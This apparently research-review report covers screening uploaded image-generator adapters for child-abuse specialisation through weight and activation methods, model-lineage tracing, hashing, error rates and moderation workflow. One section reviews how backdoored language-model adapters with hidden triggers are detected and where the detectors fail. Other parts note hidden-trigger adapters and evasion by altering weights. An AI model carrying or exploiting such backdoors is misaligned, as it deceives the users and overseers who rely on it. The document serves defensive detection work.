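The seven-category result is weaker than it looks because the categories came from different image collections, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the category. Africa and colleagues tested this with birds, which appeared in two collections. A bird detector had an AUROC of 0.957 when trained on both collections, but 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other when trained on one and tested on the other. Some of what the classifier learned therefore carried over, but some was specific to the collection. The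 benchmark is also fairly easy, since the size of the change in each layer, without its direction, was enough to distinguish the seven categories with an AUROC of 0.850.

The age test avoids this problem because all the faces came from one collection. The classifier separated adults, youths and children with an AUROC of 0.993.

Most adapters that a screen received would have nothing to do with age, so Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land. The classifier divides its probability among three age groups, so an even split would give each about 33%. The highest of the three averaged 36.7% and never exceeded 70%. By the rule of three, the classifier would probably make the mistake of giving an age group more than 70% for fewer than about 0.5% of adapters of these kinds.

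The classifier was also unsure about 100 adapters trained on people's faces without age labels: the highest probability it assigned averaged 40%. Africa and colleagues count this as a success, since it didn't mistake faces in general for children. But faces show age even without labels, so if most of these adapters depicted adults, a classifier that had learned to recognise age in general should have been fairly confident that they did. It may have learned something narrower about the faces used in its training, and so could be equally unsure about an adapter trained on pictures of one real child.

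In another test, the researchers trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with between 10% and 90% children. The classifier had not been trained on adapters from mixed sets, but its child score rose steadily with the share of children (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ordering). The score passed the midpoint when about 55% of the pictures showed children. A platform that flagged adapters only above the midpoint would miss many with a smaller share, and lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms.

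The method also worked on newer base models, with an age AUROC of 0.987 for SDXL and 0.978 for FLUX. Each base model needed its own classifier, but training one did not take many examples. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three adapters per category gave an AUROC of about 0.87, and 80 gave about 0.97. When a new image generator becomes popular, a safety team could train a few hundred harmless adapters and build an age classifier from them fairly soon, without waiting for the confirmed CSAM adapters that Gaussian probing requires.

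### Hidden triggers and altered weights

Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters to associate an age group only with a trigger word, and included harmless pictures in the training so that the adapters' ordinary output would look innocuous. They trained another 60 on an age group without a trigger word. u₁ identified the age group perfectly for the adapters without a trigger. For those with one, the AUROC was 0.83 overall, 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths.

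The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 0.33, which is the accuracy of guessing among three groups. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is only modestly better than guessing. The result for children is good, especially since a tester typing prompts might never find the trigger. However, the samples are small, and the classifier seems to have learned from other adapters with hidden ages, of which a platform would have few labelled examples.

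The hidden and open adapters were also perfectly distinguishable from each other, but a platform that flagged concealment itself would catch innocent people, because the same technique is common in ordinary personalisation. In the researchers' survey of real adapters, 12.4% of the detailed training headers listed a rare trigger word.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits, or adding random noise as large as the weights themselves, barely affected the age classifier, whose AUROC stayed at 0.985 or higher. Africa and colleagues report that two other evasion techniques were moderately effective but withhold the details.

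### Comparison with Gaussian probing

The researchers ran Gaussian probing, which averages a model's activations as it denoises random noise, on the same kinds of adapters:

| AUROC | u₁ | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |

The version of Gaussian probing in the table recorded activations only in the middle block of the network. That block was also the least informative for u₁, with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with about 0.96 for the blocks on either side. Recording more layers might have improved the results, so the table isn't strong evidence that weights are the better source of information about age.

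Combining the methods is more promising. On 860 adapters analysed with both methods, combinations reached AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.995. Their average accuracy across the categories was 88% to 90%, compared with 74% for u₁ alone and 82% for Gaussian probing alone. The two methods evidently make different mistakes, since u₁ was better on age, genera, objects and land, and Gaussian probing on birds, scenes and textures.

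Gaussian probing takes far more computation than u₁. This version used 1,024 random starts with 30 steps each, or 30,720 passes through the network per adapter. A platform could run u₁ on every upload with almost no computation and keep Gaussian probing for the uncertain cases.

### From ordinary children to CSAM

Africa and colleagues tested no CSAM adapters, and a screen for CSAM would need to recognise sexual content as well as age. An adapter trained on school portraits should get a high child score, but it is lawful. A platform could train a second classifier to recognise adult sexual content and look for adapters that score highly on both, but it is uncertain whether a CSAM adapter would. In each layer, u₁ keeps only the strongest change, so if the sexual content is stronger, u₁ may leave out the child's age. Using the three strongest directions might help, and it slightly improved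 the seven-category AUROC, from 0.979 to 0.985.

The raw-weight classifier that Suriyakumar and colleagues tried did much worse on real CSAM adapters than on adult sexual ones, which is a reason for caution about classifying adapters by their weights. A classifier that uses u₁ may do better, because u₁ contains far fewer numbers than the raw weights and leaves out the misleading size information. Organisations with lawful access to the same 126 CSAM adapters could test this without generating anything.

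The method also doesn't cover changes to the text encoder. In the survey, about half of the detailed headers recorded some text-encoder training. Most of those adapters presumably changed the image network as well, but one that changed only the text encoder would have no u₁ for this method to read. About a fifth of adapters don't change the attention layers. That gap looks easier to close, because in a test with 120 adapters, u₁ worked equally well when extracted from the other layers.

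### Backdoors in language-model adapters

Weights may also reveal backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for them in language-model adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, a retitled version of the backdoor study mentioned at the start. They reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, "when this appears, say that", so it should need only a few directions and its strength should be concentrated in the first few pieces of ΔW.

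They measure concentration in two ways. Dividing each strength σⱼ by the total gives its share πⱼ. One measure is the largest share, and the other is the entropy

H = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ

which is low when a few pieces dominate. For strengths of 8, 1 and 1, the largest share is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.64. For three equal strengths, the largest share is 0.33 and the entropy is 1.10. The software also records the strongest piece's strength, the overall size of ΔW, and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. It computes these five numbers for four attention matrices in one layer, so a classifier receives 20 numbers per adapter.

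For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. It made no mistakes. This is a strong result for such a small set of measurements, but a perfect score on 50 harmless adapters is still compatible with an actual false positive rate of almost 6%. The backdoored test adapters also had the same two kinds of trigger as the ones the classifier was fitted on, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar kind.

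The signal also depends on the model and the layer. Kurtosis alone had an average AUROC of 0.979 for one model family but 0.786 for another. Adapters were much easier to separate in late layers, where a combined separability score was 0.79, than in an earlier layer, where it was 0.07. The researchers assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade their detector.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a backdoor detector that used a single statistic, the variation in the size of the changes across an adapter's weight matrices. It separated harmless from backdoored adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 for a related model with 7 billion. At that size, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. The test on the larger model included only four harmless adapters,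 so 0.65 is a rough figure.

Lelle's thresholds also failed to transfer between ranks. One chosen for rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every harmless one at rank 32. A platform can correct for this by setting a threshold for each rank, since an adapter's settings file records its rank. Correcting for differences between base models takes more work, because each base model requires a new set of labelled adapters. Lelle's other detector, which runs the model on test phrases, worked on all three base models without adjustment. When the test phrases didn't resemble the trigger, it found 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

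### Finding a model's parent

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a model's closest relatives in weights are often its relatives in fact. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use this to reconstruct family trees. For two fully fine-tuned models P and C with L layers, their method, MoTHer, computes

d(P, C) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖Pₗ − Cₗ‖

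which is the average distance between corresponding weight matrices. In a tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models.

For LoRA, the rank of the difference is more useful. If adapters of rank 8 and 16 are each merged into a full copy of the same base model, the copies differ from the base by matrices of rank at most 8 and 16. They can differ from each other by a matrix of rank 24, in which case each copy is closer in rank to the base than to the other copy.

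The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't indicate which came first. MoTHer infers the order from kurtosis, which reflects how common extreme weights are. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found that extreme weights become more common during general training and less common during later specialisation, so a specialised model should have lower kurtosis than its parent. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits the distances and directions.

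MoTHer placed 94% to 100% of the links correctly in groups of 105 image classifiers when all models used the same type of fine-tuning, and somewhat fewer when the types were mixed. It also reconstructed the published history of five early versions of Stable Diffusion with one wrong link. The method requires each model to be labelled as general or specialised, and assumes that each has only one parent.

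Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent. They propose an "atlas" of the whole collection and a method for filling in missing links that uses information MoTHer ignores. The parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships. Compressed models had no children in 99.41% of cases, so the method doesn't treat them as possible parents. It also allows merged models to have several parents, which it usually identifies from the models' descriptions. It compares only 100 neurons per model to save computation.

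They tested the method on three groups of real models whose parents were already known:

| Base model | Links correct, MoTHer | Links correct, atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

The improvement is large, but about one link in five is still wrong. The method may also do worse on undocumented models, particularly those whose makers want to hide their origin. Upload times help only if the parent is on the same platform. For instance, when users copied banned celebrity models from Civitai to Hugging Face, the originals weren't there to compare with.

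Deleting a model can erase evidence of where its descendants came from. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on the site. One missing copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 left 3,038 broken references. A platform that removes a harmful model should keep its weights, or at least a short summary of them, so it can recognise the model's descendants later. For CSAM models, the law may limit which organisations can keep the full weights.

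Sometimes the weights are unavailable, as when a company offers a language model only through an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for such cases, which sends many random prompts to the suspected parent and child and counts how often their outputs agree. The test does the same with unrelated models, because any two language models will agree on some answers. If the suspected pair agrees significantly more often than the unrelated models, one probably came from the other, but the test doesn't show which is the parent.

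Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer which model was trained from which by measuring how much probability each model gives to the correct answers in known sets of training data. Suppose someone trains a model on arithmetic, then trains the result on translation. The final model has improved only on translation compared with its parent, but on both tasks compared with its grandparent. An improvement on exactly one task therefore suggests that two models are parent and child. Across 25 small family trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in most of the trees. But it requires knowing every task used in training, which a platform rarely would for a stranger's upload.

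### Recognising altered copies

A platform that has removed a harmful model needs to recognise copies of it. Exact hashes stop matching after any change to the file, and Kale and colleagues call for model hashing that tolerates minor modifications. They add that existing ways of identifying copies need some knowledge of the original model, which is hard to get when offenders made the model.

*Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) proposes a perceptual hash for neural networks, similar in purpose to the ones that platforms use for pictures. The hash summarises a model's weights and structure in a code with 484 positions. The number of positions where two codes differ is called the Hamming distance, so 10110 and 10010 have a distance of 1. A small distance suggests that one model is a modified copy of the other. The experiments used eight types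 of image-recognition network, most of them small, so they provide little evidence about LoRA adapters for image generators.

Weight distance still works after some large changes to a model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found that MoTHer's accuracy fell by only 4% when they set 90% of the weights to zero, and by less than 1% when they compressed half of the models. A platform's task is also much simpler than reconstructing a family tree. If it kept short summaries of 10,000 removed models, it would need at most 10,000 quick comparisons to check each new upload.

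u₁ seems a natural summary for detecting copied adapters, because rescaling and compression hardly affect it. But Africa and colleagues used it to recognise subjects, not copies, and two people who independently train adapters on the same actress might produce very similar directions. Until someone measures how similar such adapters are, a close match would be a good reason to review an adapter, but not to delete it automatically.

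### Passing a parent's assessment to its descendants

If a platform knew every upload's parent, it might hope to assess a few thousand popular models and apply the results to millions of descendants. Related models do share some properties. Horwitz and colleagues estimated models' truthfulness test scores by averaging those of their five nearest relatives. The estimates were off by about 3 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that harmful prompts designed for one model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models.

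File risks can also pass from parent to child. Nguyen and colleagues found that 136 of the models flagged by Protect AI had 419 fine-tuned children. Of these children, 43 (about 10%) were also flagged, compared with fewer than 1% of all models on Hugging Face. In one family, only four of 24 children had changed to the safer safetensors format. But a platform can scan each child's file directly, so it doesn't need to infer this risk from the parent.

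A parent model's good result on harmful content is a much less reliable guide to how its fine-tunes will behave. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites work in which LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data raised a language model's rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that, in tests of five model families, attacks often had a higher success rate after fine-tuning. The changes are also hard to predict. In the audit by Han and Takahashi, fine-tunes of the same family scored from 16 points better to 30 points worse than the official model at refusing to help with cyberattacks.

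Image adapters present a different difficulty, because a platform learns little about them from knowing their parent model. According to Horwitz and colleagues, more than 96% of computer-vision models are one step from their base model. The cartoon-dog adapter and an adapter trained on abuse imagery can both be direct children of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the platform has to examine what each adapter changed to tell them apart.

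A bad result is easier to pass on to descendant models, at least if it concerns training history. If someone trained a model on CSAM, every model fine-tuned from it also has CSAM in its history, whatever later training did to its abilities. A clean history doesn't carry over in the same way, because anyone who fine-tunes the model can add prohibited data. A merged model has the histories of all its parents, so it has prohibited data in its history if any parent does.

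A platform could therefore block or review the descendants of a model it has removed, if it has good evidence of the relationship. Because one in five inferred links is wrong, automatic removal would punish many people for models they never used. The platform could reuse a good result for a compressed copy after checking that its weights are close to the original's. Any other descendant of an approved model still needs its own check.

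## What error rates mean when every upload is screened

In its main test, Gaussian probing flagged every CSAM adapter and at most 4.21% of the ordinary ones. On a platform where nearly all uploads are harmless, most of the models flagged at these rates would be harmless.

### False alarms when harmful uploads are rare

Suppose users upload 100,000 image adapters, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM (the true share is unknown). A screen with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 95 of those 100 and 999 of the other 99,900. Its precision is therefore 8.7%, meaning that 95 of the 1,094 flagged adapters are specialised for CSAM.

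A screen with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 4.21% flags all 100 harmful adapters and about 4,206 harmless ones, so its precision is 2.3%. This case is pessimistic because Suriyakumar and colleagues measured that false positive rate only for FLUX.

In general, if π is the share of uploads that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

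The result depends heavily on π:

| Harmful adapters per 100,000 | Flags (precision) at 95% recall, 1% false positives | Flags (precision) at 100% recall, 4.21% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,009 (0.9%) | 4,220 (0.2%) |
| 100 | 1,094 (8.7%) | 4,306 (2.3%) |
| 1,000 | 1,940 (49%) | 5,168 (19%) |

A platform can't work out how many harmful uploads it has by counting flags, because the number of flags is nearly the same whether 10 or 100 adapters are harmful. If its estimate of the false positive rate were off by 0.1 percentage points, it would miscount by about 100 adapters, which is the total number of harmful ones in the main example.

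Civitai's removals are weak evidence of which row is realistic. According to Thorn (2025), the company had removed 183 models optimised for producing AIG-CSAM by January 2025 and 258 by April, an increase of about 25 a month. If users trained 200,000 adapters a month, that would be one removal for every 8,000 adapters, close to the top row. But the true share could be much higher or lower, because Civitai can remove only the models that somebody finds, some of those may have been on the site for years, and many users never publish the adapters they train.

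A screen's precision in a laboratory test is a poor guide to its precision on a platform. In a collection of 74 CSAM adapters and 1,000 ordinary ones, a screen with 100% recall and a 4.21% false positive rate would have a precision of about 64%. In the example above, the same screen has a precision of 2.3%, only because harmful adapters are much rarer there.

Even a precision of 8.7% is useful for deciding which adapters to examine, because about one in 12 flagged adapters is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. But it is far too low to justify deleting models automatically or banning their makers.

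The screen would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 50% precision with 100 harmful adapters and 95% recall. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues had around 1,000 for comparison. Their classifier chose the most probable of three classes (ordinary, adult or CSAM). A platform could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before flagging an adapter, but it would then have to measure recall again.

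Image classifiers can do better in practice. OpenAI released one for CSAM in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At another partner, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The 72% excludes less confident flags. Both figures also concern images, and the reviewers could settle each case by looking at the image, but a flagged adapter comes with no image like that.

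### How much 18, 34 or 74 adapters can prove

A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fair number of misses. The formula for clean runs of images works here too, with missed adapters in place of prohibited images. If a test finds all n adapters, the lower bound on recall at 95% one-sided confidence is

R = 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 85% for the 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 92% for the 34 for SDXL, and about 96% for the 74 for FLUX. If all 100 harmful adapters in the example were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the screen could be expected to miss as many as 15 of them.

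The calculation assumes that the tested adapters are independent random draws from the same population as the platform's future uploads, which may well be false. If ten people made the 74 FLUX adapters, and the classifier recognises either all or none of each person's work, the test amounts to ten observations instead of 74, and the bound falls to 74%. Outsiders can't check whether the assumption holds, because the adapters' origins are secret.

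Choosing the best version of a method after seeing the results can also inflate a score. The researchers compared four ways of combining evidence from different layers, but the differences were marginal, so any inflation was probably small.

An average can also hide a group for which the screen works badly. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's image classifier caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the first group made up a tenth of all cases and recall for the rest was 90%, average recall would be 87%, which would give readers no reason to suspect a problem.

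A screen for adapters could have a similar gap, depending on which children the adapters in its training set depict. Eighteen adapters are too few to check for this in practice. Even if the screen caught five out of five adapters depicting one group, that would only support a claim that its recall for that group is at least about 55%.

### The cost of computing

Gaussian probing with 1,024 random starts of 30 steps each needs about 307 million passes through the network for 10,000 adapters. At 30 passes a second, this would take one machine 119 days, or 12 machines about ten days.

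Using fewer starts greatly reduces the compute the method needs. Using 512 would halve the total, and using four, as in the CSAM test on FLUX, would reduce it to 1.2 million passes. The compute per pass also varies by model. The models in the study range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters, so a pass through FLUX probably takes many times as much compute as one through Stable Diffusion 1.5.

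The weight method of Africa and colleagues needs only linear algebra on the uploaded file. If each file took one second, a single processor would check 10,000 adapters in less than three hours. A platform already has to read every file to scan it for malware, so the check would add very little work.

### Screening in stages

The resources these checks take suggest running the least demanding ones on every upload and the most demanding only on uploads that still look suspicious. Africa and colleagues likewise describe weight screening as one layer of moderation, alongside metadata review and hash matching.

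The platform would first compare each file's hash with lists of known harmful models and block any match immediately. Everything else would go to the weight screen, and any adapters the screen flagged would go to the activation probe. If the probe also flagged an adapter, the platform would refer it to someone legally able to examine it.

Suppose the weight screen has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%. It sends 98 of the 100 harmful adapters and 4,995 harmless ones to the probe. The probe then runs on about 5,100 adapters instead of 100,000, which cuts its computing by almost 95%.

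If the probe has a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 95 of those 98 harmful adapters. The number of false alarms depends on whether the two methods wrongly flag the same harmless adapters. If their errors are unrelated, the probe flags 1% of the 4,995 harmless adapters, or about 50, and the precision is 66%. In the worst case, the weight screen has already flagged every harmless adapter that the probe would flag. All 999 of them remain as false alarms, and the precision is back to 8.7%.

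The truth is probably in between, since the two methods made different mistakes on harmless subjects. One combination that Africa and colleagues tried used whichever method was more confident about each adapter, which was the weight method 52% of the time. But this requires running both methods on every adapter, so it doesn't show how well they would work in sequence. Africa and colleagues also describe it as an analysis, not a deployed pipeline. For CSAM, the methods could easily make some of the same errors. For instance, both might misclassify an adapter trained on sexual pictures of young-looking adults.

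Staging also lowers recall, because an adapter that the weight screen wrongly clears never reaches the probe. The 98% is invented, because nobody has published a test of the weight method on CSAM adapters. A platform could look for misses by running the probe on a random sample of cleared adapters. But if it found none in 1,000, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of cleared adapters that are misses. That is three times the assumed share of harmful uploads, so a sample of this size would reveal only a very bad failure.

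### Referral

Before referring an adapter, the platform's staff can check its description, sample pictures, training header, parent model and the maker's other uploads. This should clear up some false alarms without anyone running the model. For example, an adapter is unlikely to need a police investigation if it was trained on a well-known cartoon dog, its captions match, and its maker has uploaded only cartoon dogs.

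Companies have accepted referral in principle. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a commitment to assess models before hosting them, working with law enforcement where possible so that the tests are legal and safe. There is also a precedent for requiring platforms to have a review process before they get access to a detector. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use OpenAI's image classifier only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST, which makes free online-safety software, offers a tool that does both.

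The number of referrals matters because qualified examiners are scarce. At 2,500 uploads a day, 100,000 adapters would arrive in 40 days, so a single screen with 1,094 flags would produce about 27 a day. If each flag took an examiner two hours, reviewing them would fill about seven full-time shifts a day. With 4,306 flags it would fill about 27 shifts a day, and with the 145 from the more optimistic staged example, about one.

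NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025, according to Zewe. Another 27 a day would add more work than that comparison suggests, because a suspicious adapter is much harder to assess than a picture, and more than nine in ten of these reports would be mistaken. Some examinations will end without a clear answer. The platform needs a policy for these cases, and it can reasonably refuse to host a model even if it hasn't proved that the model's maker committed a crime.

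### Holding models during review

A platform could publish each adapter immediately and remove it if a reviewer finds a problem, or hold it until the checks finish. For suspected CSAM, holding seems clearly better, because a delay does far less harm than letting people download the adapter in the meantime.

Most creators don't need to wait long, because the platform can publish an adapter as soon as it passes the automated stages. Meta reviews advertisements in a similar way. Portnoff and Simpson report that its review starts automatically before an advertisement runs and typically finishes within 24 hours, and that Meta may review the advertisement again later. Advertisers accept this even though they are paying customers, so a short wait for hobbyists uploading free models doesn't seem unreasonable.

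The wait is more serious for flagged adapters. If 27 arrive each day and examiners can handle only 20, 280 will be waiting after 40 days, and the queue will keep growing. Interest in a new model usually fades within weeks, so a long hold is almost a rejection. A firm deadline would help innocent creators but release harmful adapters whenever the examiners were busy. It would be better to let the platform's staff clear low-scoring cases quickly and to reserve long holds for high-scoring ones.

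For lawful adult content, the platform can publish the adapter with a provisional label and correct it later.

### Appeals by wrongly flagged creators

At a precision of 8.7%, more than 90% of flagged adapters are harmless, so the message to their makers shouldn't accuse them of anything. It could say that the adapter is awaiting review and invite them to explain how they trained it.

Prolific creators are especially likely to face false alarms. If each harmless upload has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, someone who uploads 50 adapters has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. With a 4.21% chance per upload, that rises to 88%. But the errors won't be independent, and a person who specialises in a subject that confuses the classifier might have almost every upload flagged. A rule that suspended accounts after three flags would mainly punish such people.

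Rerunning the probe would be a poor way to handle an appeal. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that averages from different sets of random starts were practically indistinguishable, so a rerun with new random starts would probably produce the same verdict. An appeal needs new evidence, such as the training images, and a person to judge it.

Training pictures aren't conclusive evidence, since a dishonest creator could submit a different set. The platform could train a new adapter on the submitted pictures and compare its weights with the original's, though nobody seems to have tested whether this would expose the deception. Honest creators may also have deleted their pictures or have good reasons not to share them. For example, a parent who trained an adapter on family photographs might rather lose the appeal than share them.

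Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight. A platform could reduce this risk by publishing how many appeals it receives and how many succeed, and by using its CSAM screen only to detect CSAM.

### Secret thresholds

Platforms have good reason to keep the classifier and its threshold secret, because an uploader who could see a score for every attempt could keep altering an adapter until it passed. But secrecy also makes it harder for a wrongly flagged creator to challenge the result and for outsiders to notice that the screen is failing.

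A platform could publish its error rates, including those for different groups where there is enough data, and let an independent auditor inspect the threshold in private. Someone who knows that a screen catches 90% of harmful adapters still doesn't know how to make one it will miss. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that organisations need error rates to set thresholds and decide when to involve human reviewers, and that developers withhold them partly because they fear criticism or liability.

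### Retraining as uploaders adapt

The published error rates come from tests on adapters whose makers mostly had no reason to evade these methods. Once a platform starts screening, some offenders will change how they train or save their adapters, and new base models will appear. The platform will then have to retrain the classifier and measure its performance again.

The platform can store the list of numbers that each method produces for an adapter, so retraining doesn't require running every old adapter again. For SDXL, the weight method's list has 83,200 numbers and takes up about a third of a megabyte at ordinary precision. Lists of that length for all 63,288 adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues would take up about 21 gigabytes, and a new classifier could go through them quickly. But each time a new classifier did this, a 1% false positive rate would mean over 600 false alarms,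 unless the platform kept a record of the adapters it had already cleared.

If examiners look only at flagged adapters, every harmful one they confirm is one the classifier already recognised. Retraining on those teaches it little about the harmful adapters it misses, and its recall appears perfect because nobody sees the misses. The platform should therefore also train on harmful adapters found in other ways, such as through user reports, police investigations or another platform's list, and record whether its own screen had passed them.

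It also needs to keep some confirmed adapters out of the training set to test each new version, but few are available. Setting aside 25 of the 74 FLUX adapters would leave a third fewer for training, and detecting all 25 would still support a recall of only about 89%.

### Has any platform tried this?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any hosting platform has deployed or piloted a screen for harmful specialisation in adapters' weights or activations. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote in April that some organisations might start using Gaussian probing with Thorn. In July, Zewe wrote that a hosting platform could use it, but did not name any that did. Africa and colleagues hope that law-enforcement and trust-and-safety teams will evaluate their method in more realistic settings, which suggests that nobody had yet done so.

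Exact matching is the only stage above with a public record of use for harmful content in models, at Civitai and Invoke. Thorn reported in October 2024 that Civitai had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AIG-CSAM, but the annual report gives a total of 380 up to April 2025. A running total can't fall, so Civitai may have changed how it counts.

It is also unclear whether Civitai launched the beta version of its automated prompt tests, because Thorn's progress page lists no annual report after the one for the period ending in April 2025.

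There are no published figures from real use on how many uploads a weight or activation screen flags, how many of those flags examiners confirm, or how long creators wait. A platform might be using such a screen without saying so, to avoid alerting offenders. A platform could measure how many uploads are flagged, at little risk to creators, by running a screen in the background for a few months before acting on its results. It would have to decide beforehand how to handle a very high score, because it could hardly leave an adapter online after a strong warning that the adapter was made for child abuse.
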